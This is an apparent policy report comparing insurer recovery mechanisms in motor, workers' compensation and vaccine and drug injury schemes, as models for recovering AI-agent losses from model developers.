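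The arbitrator is a claims professional from another member company, who decides the case from what the two sides submit. Under Arbitration Forums' rules (2025), insurers that sign the agreement give up the right to sue each other over the disputes it covers, but keep the legal rights and defences they would have had in court. In Claims Journal's *Arbitration Resolved Record Number of Inter-Insurer Claims Disputes in 2011* (2012), Arbitration Forums' chief executive said that arbitration saved insurers more than $700 million a year in litigation costs. The organisation resolved nearly 520,000 disputes in 2011, worth an average of $4,600 each, so the saving was about $1,350 per dispute.

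Two features of motor insurance make this possible. First, ordinary people can usually tell who caused a crash. Phillip Morgan, a legal scholar at the University of York, explains in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents* that insurers in England settle most cases using rough rules about fault. Even in court, the parties rarely call experts.

The second is that every motor insurer is sometimes the claimant and sometimes the defendant. A cheaper procedure costs an insurer money when its driver was at fault, but saves it money on the claims it brings. A model developer would nearly always be the defendant, so it would have little reason to join a system that made claims against it cheaper to bring. Legislators could force it to join, as Delaware, Kentucky, Minnesota and New York already require insurers to arbitrate disputes with each other over personal injury protection, a type of motor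 cover that pays medical bills regardless of fault.

### Knock-for-knock agreements

Some insurers have found it even cheaper to stop claiming from each other. Under a knock-for-knock agreement, each insurer pays for the damage to its own policyholder's car, no matter who caused the crash.

Suppose the customers of insurers A and B have 1,000 crashes with each other in a year, and each crash does $5,000 of damage to each car. Each insurer pays $5 million to its own customers. If each side's drivers cause half the crashes, A then recovers $2.5 million from B, and B recovers $2.5 million from A. The two recoveries cancel out, but with collection costs at 11% of the amount recovered, each insurer has spent $275,000.

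| | Insurer A's total cost | Insurer B's total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Equal fault, with recovery claims | $5.275 million | $5.275 million |
| Equal fault, knock-for-knock | $5 million | $5 million |
| A's drivers cause 60%, with recovery claims | $6.22 million | $4.33 million |
| A's drivers cause 60%, knock-for-knock | $5 million | $5 million |

The agreement benefits both insurers only while their drivers are about equally careful. If A's drivers cause 60% of the crashes, B is much better off bringing its claims against A.

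Knock-for-knock also weakens insurers' incentive to prevent crashes. With recovery claims, insurer A saves $10,000 whenever it prevents one of its own drivers from causing a crash, because it would have had to pay for both cars. Under the agreement it saves only $5,000, so although it can still raise careless drivers' premiums, it has half as much reason to do so.

A model developer has no stream of claims against its customers' insurers, so the two sides would have nothing to offset. But a liability insurer that covers the deployer in one dispute may cover the integrator in the next, and over many disputes its payments and recoveries could roughly balance. If the insurers of deployers and integrators agreed not to recover losses from each other, most of the contribution claims that might have reached the developer would stop with them.

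### Claims against manufacturers

The US figures don't separate recoveries from manufacturers, but there are good reasons to think they are small. Morgan points out that the victim of an ordinary crash can already sue over a badly designed car or faulty brakes. In practice this almost never happens, because proving that another driver was careless is so much easier. (The insurers' lawsuits over Hyundai and Kia thefts, covered later, are an exception.)

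Arbitration Forums has had trouble with other kinds of product claims. Until January 2015, its property programme, which handles losses such as house fires, required members to arbitrate claims of up to $100,000 over defective products. MWL, a law firm that brings recovery claims for insurers, explained that litigation can suit these cases better because it lets an insurer obtain the manufacturer's design records, question witnesses under oath and cross-examine the manufacturer's experts, which arbitration may not allow.

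The change soon affected a case that State Farm, a large US insurer, brought in 2015 against Watts, a maker of plumbing parts, over a 2012 loss. Watts wanted the claim to go to arbitration because both companies had signed the agreement when it still covered product claims. According to Justia's *State Farm General Insurance Co. v. Watts Regulator Co* page, the appeal court let State Farm stay in court.

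The motor programme has no such exclusion, so in principle an insurer could use it against a carmaker, provided the carmaker or its insurer is a member. But if the carmaker pays the first part of any claim itself, as large companies often do, an arbitrator can't make its insurer pay a claim that falls entirely within that part, unless a statute requires arbitration. The same limit would apply to smaller claims against a developer that bore those losses itself, and those are the claims that most need a cheap procedure.

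### The German study

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover cars that can drive themselves in some conditions. The owner is strictly liable to anyone the car injures, and the owner's compulsory insurance pays. The liability scheme leaves out manufacturers, but legislators expected motor insurers to bring recovery claims against them under existing product liability law.

Pütz, Murphy and colleagues (2018), in *Reasonable, Adequate and Efficient Allocation of Liability Costs for Automated Vehicles*, doubted that insurers would bring recovery claims over vehicle defects. Human error causes over 90% of crashes, so German motor insurers rarely investigate whether a car was defective. Most of their recovery claims are against people covered by their own policies who broke the policy's conditions. Pricing ordinary motor policies takes little engineering knowledge, so insurers have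 had little reason to hire for it. An insurer that suspected a fault in a car's driving software would struggle to prove it or even to estimate its chance of winning, and might not try.

German product liability law would make the attempt harder. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Pütz and colleagues list several further restrictions:

- The law doesn't cover damage to the defective product itself, so an insurer that pays to repair a self-driving car can't use it to recover the repair bill.
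- It covers other property only if the property is ordinarily for private use and the owner mainly used it that way. This excludes buses, lorries and road barriers.
- The manufacturer isn't liable if the defect probably arose after the car went on the market, which is awkward for cars that receive software updates. Nor is it liable if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.
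- Claims expire ten years after the car went on the market.
- The manufacturer pays nothing for the first €500 of property damage, and no more than €85 million for all the injuries that the same defect causes.

The €500 threshold hardly matters, since losses that small made up only 0.43% of what German motor liability insurers paid out in 2015. The €85 million cap could matter much more, because a single software fault might cause crashes across a whole fleet. Insurers would then have many similar claims to pool, but the cap would stop them from recovering much of the money.

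Pütz and colleagues also think that insurers may not want to win recovery claims against manufacturers. At present, a successful recovery reduces the insurer's costs and can protect the policyholder's no-claims discount. But if manufacturers ended up paying for most crashes, car owners would need much less motor insurance, and insurers would collect less in premiums to cover their overheads. The risk would move to product liability policies, which other insurers might sell, or to the manufacturers themselves.

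This argument applies better to the industry as a whole than to any single insurer. An insurer that recovers €1 million from a carmaker keeps all of it, while the fall in premiums would affect every motor insurer in the country. The conflict of interest would stop claims only if insurers held back together or each was large enough to worry about the whole market. Pütz and colleagues give no evidence that any insurer has dropped a claim for this reason. But they cite a joint position on liability law from BMW and an Allianz company, and note that German insurers lobbied to keep the existing system. If carmakers also prefer to avoid the risk, neither side has much reason to ask for a change.

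Something similar could happen with AI. Businesses buy cyber insurance because they fear losses they would have to bear themselves. If developers reliably paid for the damage their models did, some of the demand for that insurance would disappear. But AI losses are still a small part of what cyber insurers cover, so this probably matters much less to them than self-driving cars do to motor insurers.

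#### The proposed fixes

Pütz and colleagues propose that insurers should have a duty to pursue recovery claims on behalf of their policyholders. A German motor liability insurer currently has to pay justified claims and resist unjustified ones. The policyholder has no right to make the insurer pursue the manufacturer, even though their premiums may rise after the crash.

A duty like this might motivate insurers, but it wouldn't help them prove their case. It would also be hard to enforce, because an insurer could always say a case looked too weak to bring. Their second proposal seems more useful. If a car crashed while driving itself, the law would presume the car was defective, and the manufacturer would have to pay unless it could show the owner or driver was at fault, for example through poor maintenance. The manufacturer would be investigating its own product, and it already knows how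 the software works. Pütz and colleagues expect few owners to be at fault, so few cases would need to go to court.

The presumption would also reduce the cost of paying first and recovering later. Motor insurance in Germany has low expenses, about 17.9%, largely because the insurer that pays the victim almost always bears the loss. If that insurer seeks to recover the money, a second company has to handle the same claim.

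They would also change the product liability law by raising the cap on injury claims, setting clear standards for testing, adding a rule for products that change after sale, reviewing the €500 threshold and amending the private-use requirement. The EU has since replaced the directive behind the German law. The new directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, and lets courts presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

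Pütz and colleagues argue that making manufacturers pay for crashes matters even if car owners pay in the end, through the price of the car instead of their insurance premiums. If manufacturers pay, unreliable cars cost more to buy, so manufacturers have a reason to test more carefully before selling them. A motor insurer could produce some of the same effect by charging more to insure models that crash often, but this would affect the manufacturer only if buyers noticed the difference in premiums.

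### The UK's 2018 Act

The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 gives British insurers an explicit right of recovery. Its liability rules came into force in April 2021. Suppose a self-driving car misreads a lane closure, injures a cyclist and damages a parked van.

The Act applies only if the car is officially recognised as an automated vehicle and was driving itself, meaning that nobody was controlling it and nobody needed to monitor it. If the system required a human to watch the road, the cyclist has to prove that the driver was careless or bring a product liability claim. This can leave the cyclist uncompensated, because a person who is only monitoring may not be able to react in time and so may not have been careless.

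If the Act does apply, section 2 makes the car's insurer liable for the cyclist's injuries and the damage to the van. The cyclist doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. Liability for property damage is limited to £1.2 million, and section 2 doesn't cover damage to the self-driving car or purely financial losses. If the car has no insurance, its owner is liable instead. The same insurer must cover both the car and its human driver, so two insurers can't delay payment by arguing over whether the car or the human was driving.

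Section 3 reduces the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame. Section 4 lets the policy limit cover for an insured person who made prohibited changes to the car's software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. If the insurer still has to pay a victim, the policy can let it recover the money from the insured person. This is an exception to the usual rule that an insurer can't claim against its own insured. It also gives insurers an easier claim than one against the manufacturer, since proving that somebody ignored an update is much simpler than finding a fault in the update.

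Once a judgment, arbitration award or enforceable agreement sets what the insurer owes, section 5 lets it claim from anyone else who was liable to the victim. That party is "under the same liability" to the insurer, so the insurer's claim is no stronger than the victim's would have been, as in ordinary subrogation. Anything the insurer recovers beyond what it paid goes to the victim, so it can't profit from the claim, whereas it could under the unlimited subrogation that Reinker and Rosenberg propose.

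The insurer has two years to bring a section 5 claim, which is plenty of time for an ordinary crash but may be too short if the insurer wants to wait until several similar crashes reveal a pattern.

#### What the insurer can prove

Section 5 creates no new grounds for suing a manufacturer. The insurer has to rely mainly on negligence or the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and Morgan finds serious problems with both.

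To recover in negligence, the insurer has to identify a company that was careless. Different companies may have supplied the car, the driving software, the training data and the updates. The insurer then has to show what a competent company would have done differently, that the failure to do it caused the crash, and that harm of this kind was foreseeable. Each of these steps is harder when the software keeps learning after the sale.

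The 1987 Act doesn't require proof of carelessness, but the insurer must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the crash. The manufacturer has a defence if it can show that the defect wasn't there when it supplied the product, so claims over later software changes are harder. The Act defines products as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether it covers a software update sent over the internet. The manufacturer also has a defence if other producers couldn't have been expected to discover the defect with the knowledge available at the time. A car could therefore drive in a way that would be negligent for a human, even though nobody was careless in building it and it isn't legally defective, and the motor insurer would bear the loss.

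Morgan concludes that the 2018 Act moves these problems from victims to insurers without solving them. But he thinks insurers are much better placed to deal with them because they can afford experts, monitor crashes across different models and combine similar claims. An insurer can also bring a test case that no injured cyclist would, because a favourable ruling could make the insurer's later claims easier to win even if the case itself lost money.

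How much pooling helps depends on why the claims fail. It can pay for an expensive investigation that may find the defect, but it can't make software a "product" if a court decides that the 1987 Act excludes it. A test case could settle that question, but every other insurer would benefit from the ruling without paying for it, so each has some reason to wait for another to sue. Insurers also need enough crashes to pool. Morgan cites US regulators' figures of 508 reported crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems between July 2021 and December 2023, 24 of which involved serious or minor injuries. Fleets have grown since then, but an insurer's share of the claims from any one fault might still be small.

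Insurers also need data from the car. The 2018 Act doesn't require cars to record or share any, and manufacturers may not want to give insurers evidence to use against them, especially manufacturers that run their own insurance businesses. Morgan thinks this worry may be overstated because every self-driving car needs insurance, so insurers could refuse to cover cars whose makers won't cooperate, or install their own recorders. An insurer with a valuable commercial relationship with a carmaker might be reluctant to do either.

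If insurers refused to cover a carmaker's cars, nobody could legally drive them. An AI developer's customers usually don't need insurance to use its model, so a cyber insurer that refused to cover the model would have less power over the developer, which might lose a few customers.

#### Where the claims are likely to go

Goudkamp, in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, suspects that insurers will use section 5 mostly against the drivers of other vehicles. Those drivers have British insurers that can pay any judgment. The manufacturer may be foreign, and the insurer might struggle to work out which part of its corporate group was responsible. Product liability claims in Britain are also expensive and rarely succeed. If insurers don't recover from foreign manufacturers, British motorists will pay for the manufacturers' mistakes through their premiums.

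If Goudkamp is right, a statutory right of recovery won't by itself change whom insurers pursue. In AI cases too, an insurer with that right would probably pursue a local deployer with liability insurance rather than a developer in another country.

There is no record yet of how section 5 works in court. When Goudkamp wrote, no car on sale in Britain was advanced enough to fall under the 2018 Act, and no court had considered its liability rules. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which sets up a new process for authorising self-driving cars. Morgan, writing while it was still a bill, noted that it made no other changes to the 2018 Act. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

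Two other reforms could make section 5 claims more practical. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended that self-driving cars keep records of when the system was switched on or off and when it detected a collision. The government agreed to consult on rules for sharing such data. The Commission also began a review of product liability in 2025, which could address the problems that Morgan identifies in the 1987 Act.

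Insurers may not have to prove a defect to recover from some carmakers. Volvo, for example, has said that it will accept liability for crashes that its cars cause while driving themselves. An insurer could then bill the manufacturer much as it now bills another driver's insurer. The two could still disagree about whether the car was driving itself at the time, but the car's records should usually settle that.

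## Workers' compensation: recovery from equipment makers

Workers' compensation in the United States closely resembles the AI proposal. An employer's insurer pays an injured worker regardless of fault, and in exchange the worker can't sue the employer. The worker can still sue anyone else who caused the injury, such as the maker of a defective machine, and the insurer can recover what it paid from the proceeds. If an AI scheme worked the same way, the deployer would take the employer's place and the model developer would take the machine maker's. Victims would get paid quickly, and they would be more likely to sue the developer because they couldn't sue the deployer.

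### The worker's lawsuit and the insurer's lien

Workers have a strong reason to sue the equipment maker. Compensation benefits cap payment for lost wages and pay nothing for pain and suffering (Rabin, 2024, *Accommodating Tort Law*), while a lawsuit can recover both. So the worker usually brings the claim, and the insurer has a right to be repaid from the award, called a lien.

The insurer's share depends on the state. Deloitte Consulting's *Ohio Bureau of Workers' Compensation Comprehensive Study* (2009) compares the rules in nine states. Suppose a press crushes a worker's hand. The insurer pays $100,000 in benefits, the worker's whole loss is $400,000, and the maker of the press settles for $180,000. The worker's lawyer charges a third of the settlement.

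- **Illinois** repays the insurer first, but the insurer gives up 25% of its share to the worker's lawyer. It therefore gets $75,000. The worker gets the other $80,000, less the lawyer's third, which leaves about $53,000.
- **Ohio** takes the lawyer's $60,000 off the top. It then divides the remaining $120,000 in proportion to the benefits paid ($100,000) and the loss that the benefits didn't cover ($300,000). The insurer gets $30,000 and the worker gets $90,000.

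The maker pays $180,000 in both states, so the split affects deterrence only by changing who finds it worthwhile to bring a claim. Ohio's rule gives the worker more reason to sue and the insurer less.

If the worker doesn't sue, the insurer often can. Michigan lets the insurer sue after a year. In Washington State, a worker who decides not to sue automatically transfers the claim to the state fund or a self-insured employer. The fund can then seek damages for pain and suffering too. This resembles the unlimited subrogation that Reinker and Rosenberg propose, except that the worker receives any surplus.

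States also protect the lien when a worker settles without telling the insurer. In Ohio, the worker and the equipment maker then both become liable for the insurer's full share.

Recoveries in this system depend heavily on workers bringing their own lawsuits. Deloitte Consulting notes that this is true of Ohio's state fund, which insures most of the state's employers. An AI insurer often couldn't rely on its customers to sue. In the purchasing-agent example, the customer's insurer covered all but $50,000 of the loss, so the customer has little reason to sue and the insurer would have to bring the case itself. The comparison with workers' compensation works better for physical injuries, where victims may have large losses that no insurer has paid.

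### How much money comes back

Few workers' compensation cases lead to a claim against a third party. Bernstein (1977), in *Third Party Claims in Workers' Compensation*, cites a federal survey in which 2.1% of cases closed in 1974, or about 31,500 of 1.5 million, involved one. These include claims against careless drivers and subcontractors as well as machine makers.

Bernstein estimates that these claims returned about $190 million to employers and their insurers, when the system was paying $5.5 billion a year in benefits. That is a recovery rate of about 3.5%, compared with 14% for US collision insurance. The estimate is rough because it assumes that insurers recovered an average of about $6,000 in every case. Health insurers recover much less, probably 0.2% to 0.3% of claims or premiums, according to the Department of Labor's *Trends and Practices in Healthcare Subrogation*.

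Many injuries have no outside party to blame, so the low rate doesn't prove that insurers neglect good claims. Risk Control Services' *2025 Workplace Safety Index* (2025) attributes about 41% of the cost of serious non-fatal injuries in manufacturing to overexertion from handling objects and falls on level ground, and 8.8% to workers getting caught in or compressed by equipment or other objects. An AI insurer might find a possible claim against a developer in a larger share of its AI losses, because a model would be involved in all of them.

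Bernstein estimates that these claims cost third parties about $1.57 billion in total, including legal and administrative expenses. Only about an eighth of that repaid compensation benefits. The exact fraction depends on his assumption that damages averaged five times the benefits, but most of the financial pressure on machine makers seems to have come from damages that workers claimed for themselves. If those workers would have sued anyway, the insurers' liens redirected some of the money without increasing what the makers paid.

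Workplace injuries mattered more to product makers than to compensation insurers. A federal task force that studied product liability claims in 1976 and 1977 found that at least 10% came from workplace accidents, according to the law professor Michael Krauss, who is quoted in Litigation and Trial (2014), a lawyer's blog. Krauss adds that workplace injuries may have accounted for up to 40% of the money paid, but the blog objects that he gives no source. If both figures were right, the average workplace claim would have cost about six times as much as other product claims. That's possible, because workers with minor injuries are more likely to accept their benefits and not sue. The blog also points out that many workplace product claims probably involve cars, so the 10% doesn't measure claims over industrial machinery.

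### What the claims cost

Product claims are expensive to pursue and to defend. In a 1977 insurance industry survey that Bernstein cites, product injury claims cost 35 cents to handle for every dollar paid out, and lawyers received 83% of that handling cost. The claimant's lawyer typically took 20% to 35% of the award. So for every $1.35 that a maker and its insurer spent, between 65 and 80 cents reached the worker and the compensation insurer.

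Defending a product claim cost an average of $3,500, almost as much as the average compensation award of $4,278 for a permanent partial disability. Bernstein assumes that claims for temporary injuries were generally too small to be worth pursuing.

The recovery unit of Ohio's state workers' compensation fund received 13,140 claims for injuries that occurred between 2003 and April 2008, mostly from the fund's own staff. It abandoned about 3,000 of them, 57% because it thought it couldn't collect and 31% because it had no right to recover. Its average recovery was $7,593. Deloitte Consulting calculates average legal fees at 24% of this, compared with the 11% that motor insurers spend on recovery. The percentage may be lower for litigated claims, because lawyers handled the more valuable cases and the average recovery appears to cover all cases.

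Some claims may never have reached the unit. The fund processed simple medical claims automatically. Its software flagged injuries that might involve someone else's fault, but Deloitte Consulting thought it could miss some. Each recovery specialist also handled 400 to 500 cases, when 250 to 300 would have been more effective. This workload made it harder to get involved before the worker and the other party settled.

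The size of a claim matters especially when an insurer seeks recovery from a manufacturer. The insurer may need an engineer to show that a machine's design was defective, and the engineer's fee is no lower when the worker's injury is minor. An insurer trying to prove that an AI model was at fault would have the same problem unless it could pool claims.

Product makers usually paid something once they faced a claim. In a 1976 survey by a machinery trade group, which Bernstein also cites, companies paid in about 64% of the product claims they had resolved since 1970. Most of these payments didn't involve a lawsuit. Only 7% of resolved claims ended in a court judgment, and the companies won more than two-thirds of those. This suggests that w, the chance of getting some payment in the cost-share formula, was fairly high for the claims people brought, which were probably stronger than average.

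### When the employer was careless

The lien causes problems when the employer was partly to blame, for example for removing a machine's safety guard or skipping maintenance. When Bernstein wrote, only one state gave the maker a right to contribution from the employer. In most others, the worker could collect full damages from the maker, and the employer's insurer could use the award to recover the benefits it had paid, even if the employer was mostly responsible for the accident.

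Recovering claim costs from equipment makers weakens the employer's incentive to prevent accidents, because insurers base premiums partly on what they pay after recoveries. If Ohio's state fund recovers 40% of a claim's cost, for example, it generally counts 40% less against the employer. The insurer also has less reason to inspect the employer's workplace. These incentives may be important, since *Promoting Safety Through Workers' Compensation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1989) estimates that workplace death rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation.

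Suppose the employer in the press example was 60% at fault and the maker 40%. The worker's loss is still $400,000, and the insurer has paid $100,000 in benefits. Ignoring legal costs, four possible rules give:

| Rule | Maker pays | Employer's insurer bears | Worker receives in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker pays all damages, insurer keeps full lien | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Damages and lien both fall by the benefits paid | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
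| Maker pays its 40%, insurer keeps full lien | $160,000 | $0 | $160,000 |
| Maker pays its 40%, lien falls by 60% | $160,000 | $60,000 | $220,000 |

The third rule is the worst for the worker, because the maker pays only for its own share of the fault while the insurer still takes back everything it paid. The worker therefore bears the cost of the employer's carelessness. Reducing the insurer's lien returns some of that cost to the insurer. According to Deloitte Consulting, Illinois doesn't reduce the lien for the employer's fault, while Kentucky's rules can reduce what the insurer recovers.

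The second rule comes from a product liability bill that the U.S. Congress passed in 1996 and President Clinton vetoed. If the maker blamed the employer, it would have to prove the employer's fault by clear and convincing evidence, and the insurer could contest the claim in court. If the maker succeeded, the damages it owed and the insurer's lien would both fall by the full amount of the benefits, and the maker could claim nothing further from the employer. If the court found the employer not at fault, the maker would have to pay the insurer's legal fees.

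This rule spares the court from dividing the blame into percentages, but it can be harsh. The insurer would lose its whole lien whether the employer was 5% or 95% at fault. The bill also provided that the damages the maker owed shouldn't otherwise fall because the employer had misused or altered the machine, so a maker that was only slightly at fault could still have to pay most of the worker's loss.

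#### A deployer that misuses a sound model

If a deployer misuses a sound model, its insurer should have no recovery claim against the developer. In the purchasing-agent example, the procurement firm gave its agent credentials that could delete records. If the agent worked as well as anyone could reasonably expect and the problem was the credentials, the developer isn't liable. The firm's insurer then has nobody upstream to recover from, and the firm keeps its full incentive to be careful.

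The harder case combines a small fault in the model with a serious mistake by the deployer. Suppose the deployer was 75% at fault and its insurer pays the customer's whole $400,000 loss under a no-fault scheme. If the law let the insurer recover everything from the developer, the deployer could give its agents dangerous permissions and leave the developer to pay for the harm. Reducing the recovery by the deployer's share of the fault would leave a claim of $100,000. An ordinary contribution claim between two liable parties would give a similar result, so the problem would arise mainly under a statute that protects deployers from lawsuits and also gives their insurers full recovery.

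But the reduction makes claims against the developer less worth bringing. If a case costs $200,000, as assumed earlier, the insurer might bring a $400,000 claim but not a $100,000 one. The developer would then pay nothing for its 25% share. Pooling would help less here, because someone would still have to assess each deployer's mistake.

#### Contracts that send the cost back

Contracts can shift much of this liability back to employers. Bernstein describes how American dockworkers once sued shipowners under a rule that made the owners almost automatically liable for unsafe ships. The shipowners then sued the dockworkers' employers for breaking an implied promise to work safely. The compensation system was supposed to limit the employers' liability, but they or their insurers paid large damages, and the employers raised their prices to shipowners to cover the cost.

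In 1972 Congress enacted a compromise among the groups involved. Dockworkers lost the right to sue over unseaworthy ships and received higher compensation benefits. Bernstein wanted to extend this bargain to other industries by replacing lawsuits against third parties with compulsory contributions to a compensation fund. Companies would pay less if they adopted particular safety measures.

An AI developer could create the same circular flow of money by requiring its customers to cover any claims against it. If an insurer then won a claim against the developer, the insurer's own policyholder might have to reimburse the developer. To change developers' incentives, a law that let insurers recover from developers would therefore need to limit such requirements.

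### Whether machines became safer

Machine-related deaths at work in the United States fell by half between 1980 and 1995, according to Litigation and Trial, which gives product liability some of the credit. This is plausible, but federal safety inspections, automation and the decline of manufacturing jobs could also explain much of the fall. The compensation records show the number of claims and the amounts paid, but they don't link those payments to changes in particular machines, so they can't isolate the effect of lawsuits.

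Comparing states wouldn't help much either. Ohio's compensation fund regained the right to recover from third parties in April 2003, after the state's Supreme Court had found an earlier law unconstitutional. But a company that sells the same press nationwide has little reason to redesign it when one state changes its law.

Bernstein is sceptical that third-party claims deter accidents in general, but he makes an exception for product makers because they control the design and know what mistakes cost them. Even they might respond by limiting their warranties instead of changing the product. Viscusi, an economist who has studied how workers' compensation and product liability interact, is more confident. In *Product and Occupational Liability* (1991), he concludes that product liability costs influence how safe designs are and how often companies introduce new products. He adds that economists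 haven't determined the best level of liability.

Liability can improve a design only if the maker expects it in time. Asbestos workers relied more on product liability claims than on workers' compensation, according to *Asbestos Claims*, a study from the Workers Compensation Research Institute. But as Econlib points out, liability for asbestos arrived decades after workers' first exposure, so companies that hadn't anticipated it had no financial reason to protect those workers.

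Claims over AI agents should arrive much sooner, but developers also replace their models much faster than factories replace their machines. In Ohio, recoveries for injuries in 2003 came an average of about two years after the injury. If recoveries from AI developers took that long, a developer might have replaced the model several times before paying, and the insurer's claim would often come too late to get the original fault fixed. The payment could still lead the developer to improve later models, and a developer that expected to pay would have reason to make its models safer before release.

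## Medicines and vaccines: recovery from manufacturers

Unlike a worker whose hand goes into a press, a patient who has a heart attack after a year on a painkiller usually can't be sure what caused it, because people who never took the drug have heart attacks too. Several countries have therefore made it easier for people injured by medicines to get paid, but recovering the money from the manufacturer has turned out to be much harder than paying them.

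### The US vaccine fund

Congress created the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program in 1986, when it feared a shortage of childhood vaccines. *Strong Medicine* (Roller, 2013) says that the programme can fully compensate an injured person even if the manufacturer made the vaccine as safe as possible, and that one of its aims was to reduce lawsuits against manufacturers. The claimant files a petition against the government. If the injury appears in an official table and meets its conditions, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it prevents, so a flu shot is taxed 75 cents and a measles, mumps and rubella shot is taxed $2.25.

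By August 2026 the programme had decided 26,670 petitions and found 13,310 of them compensable, according to *Data & Statistics* (2026) from HRSA, the federal health agency that runs the programme. Claimants had received $5.02 billion, or about $378,000 per award. Their lawyers had received another $650 million, since the programme pays reasonable legal fees even for many petitions that fail. A decision takes two to three years on average, which is slow for a scheme that is supposed to pay first. American Action Forum's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* lists administrative delays among the reasons the programme faces renewed scrutiny.

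The programme isn't especially cheap to run either. In the 2024 fiscal year, claimants received $150 million and lawyers $53 million. The U.S. Treasury's *Vaccine Injury Trust Fund* (2024) lists another $32 million for the court that hears the petitions and the Justice Department, which defends against them. HRSA spends about $15 million a year on administration, according to a later budget on the *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program Trust Fund* page of OpenOMB, which publishes White House spending approvals. These costs, including lawyers' fees, come to about 67 cents for every dollar that claimants received. Shavell's figure for ordinary liability was a dollar or more, so the programme saves money, but claimants and the government still spend a lot arguing about whether a vaccine caused an injury.

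### A recovery right with little to recover

The *Subrogation* section of the U.S. Code (2010) gives the fund "all rights of the petitioner" once it has paid, up to the amount of the payment. As written, this is the same arrangement as the AI proposal.

There is no clear sign that the government has ever used this right. In the 2024 accounts, the fund's income consists of tax, interest and refunds of money that agencies hadn't spent. The Treasury's accounts for 2022 and 2005 also list no receipts from manufacturers. These accounts cover only three years out of nearly four decades, so they can't rule out an occasional recovery. Another OpenOMB budget page attaches the recovery clause as a footnote to $2.2 million of recovered payments but doesn't identify who returned the money. The same footnote appears beside a $20 million transfer between government accounts, so it may be boilerplate. Recoveries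 large enough to worry a manufacturer would probably be easier to find.

One reason for the lack of recoveries is that the fund pays many claims that would lose in court. A lawsuit against the manufacturer requires proof of fault as well as medical causation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*. About 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. To recover that money from the manufacturer, the government would have to prove causation, which it had not accepted when it settled with the patient.

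The law also protects manufacturers from most of the claims the fund could take over. They aren't liable for unavoidable side effects if they made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that this rule bars every claim over a vaccine's design, even if a safer design was possible (Congressional Research Service, 2011). The remaining claims are mainly over faulty batches and inadequate warnings, and the law generally presumes that a warning was adequate if the manufacturer followed federal requirements.

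Finally, nobody has much reason to bring a claim. Under the original 1986 law, a court that had awarded compensation could send the case to the health secretary and the Attorney General, with a recommendation on whether to investigate or sue. Congress deleted that provision in 1987, before the programme began taking petitions. The fund doesn't need the money either. It held $4.6 billion of investments in September 2024, and it earned $155 million in interest that year, more than claimants received.

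An AI statute could easily repeat this combination by paying victims on weak proof while protecting developers from lawsuits. A subrogation clause would then add almost nothing to a developer's share of the costs.

Congress protected vaccine makers because they might otherwise have stopped making vaccines. Reason's *We Lost the Lyme Vaccine* (2026) opposes Senator Rand Paul's bill to change their liability, warning that the country would lose more vaccines. Vaccines bring in about $73 billion of the pharmaceutical industry's $1.74 trillion in annual revenue, so a large drug company can stop making one and stay in business. An AI developer is less likely to abandon its main product, though it might stop selling it for risky uses such as medical advice.

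COVID-19 vaccines fall under a separate programme that protects manufacturers even more strongly, making them immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. The programme had decided 8,004 claims and compensated 90 people by June 2026, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). Most claimants therefore get no compensation and have no realistic chance to sue.

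### Sweden and Germany

Drug companies in Sweden set up a voluntary insurance scheme in 1978 that now covers nearly all medicines sold there. A patient has to show that a medicine probably caused the injury, but not that the medicine was defective or that anyone was careless. The scheme doesn't pay for side effects that the patient should reasonably accept given the seriousness of the illness. It typically handles hundreds of claims a year.

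A patient who accepts compensation generally has to transfer any claim for damages to the insurer. But the manufacturers fund the scheme in proportion to their sales, so if the insurer recovered money from one of them, it would mostly shift costs among the companies that pay its premiums. That would help deterrence, because the company with the dangerous drug would pay more, but the companies have little reason to want an insurer they fund to sue them.

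The scheme also limits its total payments for harm from one product. Hundreds of young Swedes developed narcolepsy after receiving Pandemrix, a vaccine against the 2009 swine flu. Parliament passed a law in 2016 to cover compensation above the scheme's limits, so taxpayers, rather than the manufacturer, pay the excess.

Germany relies on liability. After the thalidomide disaster, it passed a medicines law that took effect in 1978 and made drug companies strictly liable for deaths and significant injuries caused by their drugs. Companies must have insurance or a bank guarantee for these claims. They aren't liable for known side effects that medical science considers tolerable given the drug's benefits. Compensation is limited to €600,000 per person and €120 million per drug, with separate limits for annual payments.

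Statutory health insurers cover about 90% of Germans, and German law automatically transfers a patient's claim to the insurer to the extent that the insurer pays for treatment. Germany also has strict liability and compulsory cover. Supporters of the AI proposal might want all of these features, but successful claims have been rare in Germany, largely because causation is difficult to prove.

In 2002, Germany tried to make it easier for patients to prove that a drug had injured them. The law now presumes that a drug caused an injury if it was capable of doing so in the circumstances, and injured patients can demand information from the company about the drug's effects. But the presumption doesn't apply if something else could also have caused the injury, such as smoking in the case of a heart attack. Another medicine doesn't normally count as an alternative cause. A similar rule for AI would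 not help insurers much if a developer could defeat it by pointing to a deployer's badly written instructions.

### Liens on patients' settlements

In the United States, a health insurer can try to recover money from a drug company through subrogation. But it is usually easier to wait for the patient to sue and then claim a share of the settlement through a lien, as a workers' compensation insurer does.

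Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, has the strongest right. It can collect from the patient, the patient's lawyer or the company that paid the settlement, and it can claim double damages from a company that should have repaid it and didn't. But someone generally has to establish the company's responsibility first, for example through a settlement or a judgment, so even this statutory right depends heavily on patients bringing their own lawsuits.

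Medicare also bears its share of the patient's legal costs. If Medicare has paid $30,000 for treatment and the patient's lawyer takes 32% of the settlement, Medicare gets back $20,400. Its collection cost is then 32%, compared with 11% for motor insurers and 24% for Ohio's workers' compensation fund.

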